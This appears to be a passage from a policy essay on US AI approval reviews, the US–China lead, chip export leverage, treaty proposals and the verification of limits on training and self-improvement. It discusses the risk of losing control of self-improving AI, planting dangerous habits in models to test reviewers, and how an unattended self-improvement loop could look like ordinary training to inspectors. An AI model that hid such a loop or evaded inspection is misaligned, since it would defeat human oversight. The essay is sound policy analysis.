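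Tegmark puts the chance of losing control of superintelligence without regulation above 90 per cent, while Ball puts the chance that AI takes over and kills large numbers of people at around 0.01 per cent. Reviews could be worth their cost even at Ball's figure. Fifty reviews at $5 billion each would cost $250 billion. With a 0.01 per cent chance of disaster, reviews that caught half of the dangerous models would justify that spending if the disaster cost more than $5,000 trillion. Human extinction would exceed that amount even if each of 8 billion lives were valued at only $1 million.

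Calculations like this can justify almost any precaution against almost any imagined catastrophe, and Carpenter and Ezell warn against choosing the strictest rule just because someone can describe a terrible outcome. Ball would also reject the assumption that reviewers catch half of the dangerous models. He thinks an approval regime might make AI less safe. If it catches nothing that companies would have missed, it isn't worth having, however likely a disaster is.

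An authority can begin to measure the share of dangerous models its reviewers catch, unlike the probability of extinction. One team could train dangerous habits into some models, mix them with normal ones, and see how many the reviewers find. If they found only one in ten, Congress would know that approval was mostly causing delay. A high score would be encouraging but less conclusive, because the team can plant only dangers it has thought of. Bank regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but none included a large enough fall in house prices.

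## Would approval work if other countries did not require it?

An American approval law could stop Larkfield from launching its model, but it could not stop a developer in Hangzhou from building a similar one, or stop people from using capable models they had already downloaded. Opponents conclude that the law would slow the companies that obey it and let companies outside its jurisdiction take the lead.

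In September 2026, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that "China will overlap us" if the government began to regulate AI development, according to Murphy's *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question* (2026). Two days later, he said that a moratorium would cost the United States its edge, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026). President Trump called the campaign for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China pull ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

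Johnson argued mainly against a moratorium. The open-ended pause in the Sanders–Casar bill is one, but a 90-day review may not be. Whether such a review would let foreign developers catch up depends on how far ahead U.S. developers are.

### How long is the American lead?

Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* that on 3 December 2026 the best model with downloadable weights, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on the market. In October, Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

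ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* starts from another Epoch AI figure, that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average. The figure compares release dates, but American companies often use their best models internally for months before release, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk therefore adds about two months to the American lead.

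Much of the lead comes from chips. The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that this advantage alone should put the American laboratories about 13 months ahead, and that Chinese developers recover about six and a half of those months through distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. In September, three American security agencies called the practice aggressive and malicious. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies distil.

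### How long could a review last?

Suppose American law holds every new model back for $R$ months before release. Chinese developers then have to wait longer for models to copy, so a share $d$ of the delay passes on to them. A lead of $G$ months survives if

$$G-(1-d)R > 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad R < \frac{G}{1-d}.$$

The current lead over Kimi is three months, so a review could last up to three months before Kimi caught up if none of the delay passed on to Kimi, or up to six months if half of it did. In cybersecurity, where the lead is about six and a half months, the limits would be about six and a half and 13 months, respectively.

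In the worst case, then, a 90-day review would use up almost all of the lead in released models. That loss would not grow, because each later model would also arrive 90 days late. Larkfield could also keep using its model for research during the review. ChinaTalk therefore expects release delays to preserve the true gap, and perhaps widen it.

A review before internal use can set a developer back further because the delays can add up. If Larkfield had to wait 90 days before each new model could help build the next, and it produced two generations a year, it could lose up to six months of progress every year. A seven-month lead over Chinese developers would be gone in 14 months if they did not slow down. The real loss would be smaller, since research would continue with the older model. Still, the reviews that do most to control self-improvement also put the lead at most risk, so an authority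 should reserve long reviews for models much more capable than their predecessors.

American companies are also trying to stop distillation. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning, and Anthropic has early evidence that this cut the amount of data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If such measures keep working, the American lead should grow, but a slowdown by American developers would no longer slow Chinese ones much. Coding is among the most useful skills for AI research and the hardest to protect. A customer who uses an agent to write software can see which files it edits and which tests it runs, and can train another model on those actions.

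### One company's six-week delay

Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The AI Futures Project estimated on 1 December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland, who reported the estimate, thinks it is slightly too low.

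The effect is small because Anthropic delayed only one stage of work, once, while its other research continued. In Lifland's model, Anthropic's 14-day wait would have a larger effect if the company kept to it, because the wait applies to every new frontier model.

A rule binding every developer might gain more than the estimated two or three days, because a company that slows down alone is under pressure from its rivals to speed up again. Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI's safety framework has since 2025 allowed the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without them. A national law would not remove the pressure from abroad. A law that delayed only pretraining, and not the rest of the research, might not gain much time either.

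The delay also serves purposes that the figure of two or three days doesn't measure. Anthropic is using the time partly to protect its model's weights, and a thief who copied them could wipe out a lead of several months overnight.

### Models that anyone can download

Khanna told a hearing in December that China's freely downloadable models have far fewer safeguards against use in cyberattacks than most American ones, IANS reported.

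Suppose the authority refuses to approve Larkfield's model because it is too good at finding flaws in hospital software. If the gap in cybersecurity stays the same, anyone will be able to download a similarly capable model in six or seven months. Requiring approval would therefore delay misuse rather than prevent it, but hospitals could use that time to repair their systems. They could repair more if the authority let trusted security teams use Larkfield's model in the meantime.

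Downloading a model is not enough to continue its development, because automated research at the frontier needs a great many chips for experiments, and few organisations have them. An approval law could also cover American cloud companies that host foreign models, but it would be much harder to enforce against a firm that quietly ran a copy on its own computers.

### Customers and chips as leverage

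A foreign drug company needs the FDA's approval to sell a medicine in the United States, wherever it makes the medicine. Congress could apply the same rule to AI, so that a Chinese developer would have to accept inspection or give up its American customers. The rule would work best on companies that sell their models. It would have little effect on a developer that gives its model away, and none on a military laboratory. It also would not cover sales in other countries, where Khanna worries that Chinese models will become the default if the best AI is no longer American.

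Belfield instead proposes using access to chips as leverage. An international agency would certify each country's rules on frontier AI, and countries without certification could not import advanced chips. He points out that many steps in making these chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas controlled nuclear goods each have 6 to 59 manufacturers. That makes a chip agreement easier to enforce, at least until China can make enough advanced chips of its own. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls have slowed China's progress but can only delay very powerful Chinese AI. If so, the United States should use this leverage while it still has it.

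The Trump administration has moved the other way. In January it was easing a ban on sales of advanced chips to China, including Nvidia's H200, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). The Institute for Progress's estimate gives a rough idea of the cost. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so if each is worth the same, each adds about

$$\frac{13}{\log_2 16} = 3.25\ \text{months}.$$

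Chip sales that let Chinese developers double their computing power could therefore shorten the American lead by about as much as a 90-day delay in American research. It is inconsistent to reject a 90-day review because it would shorten the lead but accept sales that could shorten it just as much, even if, as supporters argue, the sales keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips.

### Would winning the race help?

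Khanna questions whether the country that builds self-improving AI first would win anything. He told NBC that China does not want to lose control of AI either, and he thinks the risk is greater for a closed society. China's standards administration has also warned that AI may go beyond human control, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. Chen Yixin, who heads the Ministry of State Security, warned of a different threat in a September essay: hostile forces using AI against China's political system and infrastructure. A government might take that threat as a reason to build faster.

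Khanna's point supports some American restraint even without a treaty. If American companies are ahead, they will probably reach the dangerous level first, so American rules would cover the first dangerous systems. But American restraint can postpone the danger only until another country catches up. Lifland thinks a slowdown would have to last many years to make the risk very small, which is far longer than any estimate of the American lead, and concludes that the United States probably needs an agreement with China.

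### What Khanna and Amodei would ask of China

At their September summit, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to begin a dialogue on AI risks. Johnson accepts that the two leaders should "make commitments to one another", but he rejects a transnational regulator.

Khanna has proposed five principles for a treaty: a global pause on recursive self-improvement, a global pause on artificial general intelligence (which he defines as AI that exceeds human capabilities), mandatory kill switches, mandatory auditing, and verification. A working group of American and Chinese technologists would draft common safeguards. By December he had conceded that a comprehensive treaty was not imminent with Trump in office, but he named steps the two countries could take sooner. China would stop its companies from automating cyberattacks, and each government would restrict access to its most advanced models for biology.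 He still wants both countries to stop short of artificial general intelligence.

In an interview quoted by A Plebe's Site's *Silly* (2026), Amodei hoped that Trump and Xi could first agree to ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons. A joint "speed limit" on AI progress would come later, and he expected it to be "very difficult" because of AI's military value. The weapons ban is the more realistic start because neither government gains much from helping terrorists make a virus. But it would not limit self-improvement, so it would not address Johnson's objection to an approval law.

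Amodei also wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to stop unauthorised distillation, according to *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express. The state-run *Global Times* called his essay a "Cold War playbook". Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to computing power. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), Salib and Simon Goldstein argue that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States threaten to restrict trade to get a deal that limits both countries.

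Lifland wants an early pause in American AI research, partly to show China that the United States is serious before the two countries negotiate. Under this plan, if China seemed determined to race whatever happened, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. The pause might make the American offer more credible, but it would also use up months of the lead that gives China a reason to negotiate.

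### What inspectors would have to check

Any of these agreements would need a way to catch cheating. A limit on large training runs is the easiest to check, because such runs need large buildings, a great deal of electricity and chips that governments can track from the factory. Suppose Larkfield has 500,000 chips, each able to carry out $10^{15}$ useful operations a second. Training its main model took $3\times10^{26}$ operations, enough to occupy about 39,000 of those chips for 90 days. Belfield describes a method in which auditors send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run, and the auditors can detect the delay without learning what the chip is computing.

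To verify a limit on self-improvement, however, inspectors have to know what the chips are computing. Larkfield's unattended loop uses $10^{23}$ operations a night, which would take one chip about 28,000 hours. That is roughly 1/430 of the company's daily computing capacity. If inspectors examined chip-hours at random and always recognised the loop, 1,300 checks would give them a 95 per cent chance of finding it. That number of checks is manageable, but recognising the loop is much harder. From outside, it may look like ordinary training, and the work of Larkfield's research agents may look like any other programming. Inspectors would have to read code and logs to find out whether a person had chosen the experiments and whether the result would go into the next model.

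Those records also contain the company's most valuable secrets. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to verifying any slowdown. But Zvi reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic and OpenAI are not giving evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect intellectual property. If they hesitate to show these records to an American nonprofit, they are very unlikely to show them to Chinese officials, and Chinese companies have the same reason to refuse American officials.

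Arms control offers a partial solution. Falcucci notes in *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* that Amodei mentioned the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks in his September essay. The first agreement from those talks, in 1972, limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. Both sides then fitted more warheads to each missile. A limit on chips would have a similar weakness, because self-improving AI would find more efficient methods. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would make much less sense if algorithms improved significantly or if developers could spread training across many sites.

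Researchers are working on ways to check claims about AI without exposing secrets. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* compares this work with Project Vela, an American programme that developed ways to detect nuclear tests, and with the Joint Verification Experiment nearly three decades later, in 1988, when American and Soviet scientists measured explosions at each other's test sites. The Institute for Progress recommends using the new US–China dialogue to prepare verification measures and draft guidelines on rapid gains in capability. A first agreement that covered large training runs and the number of chips used for research would miss some self-improvement, but it would be more credible because each side could check much of the other's compliance without reading its code.
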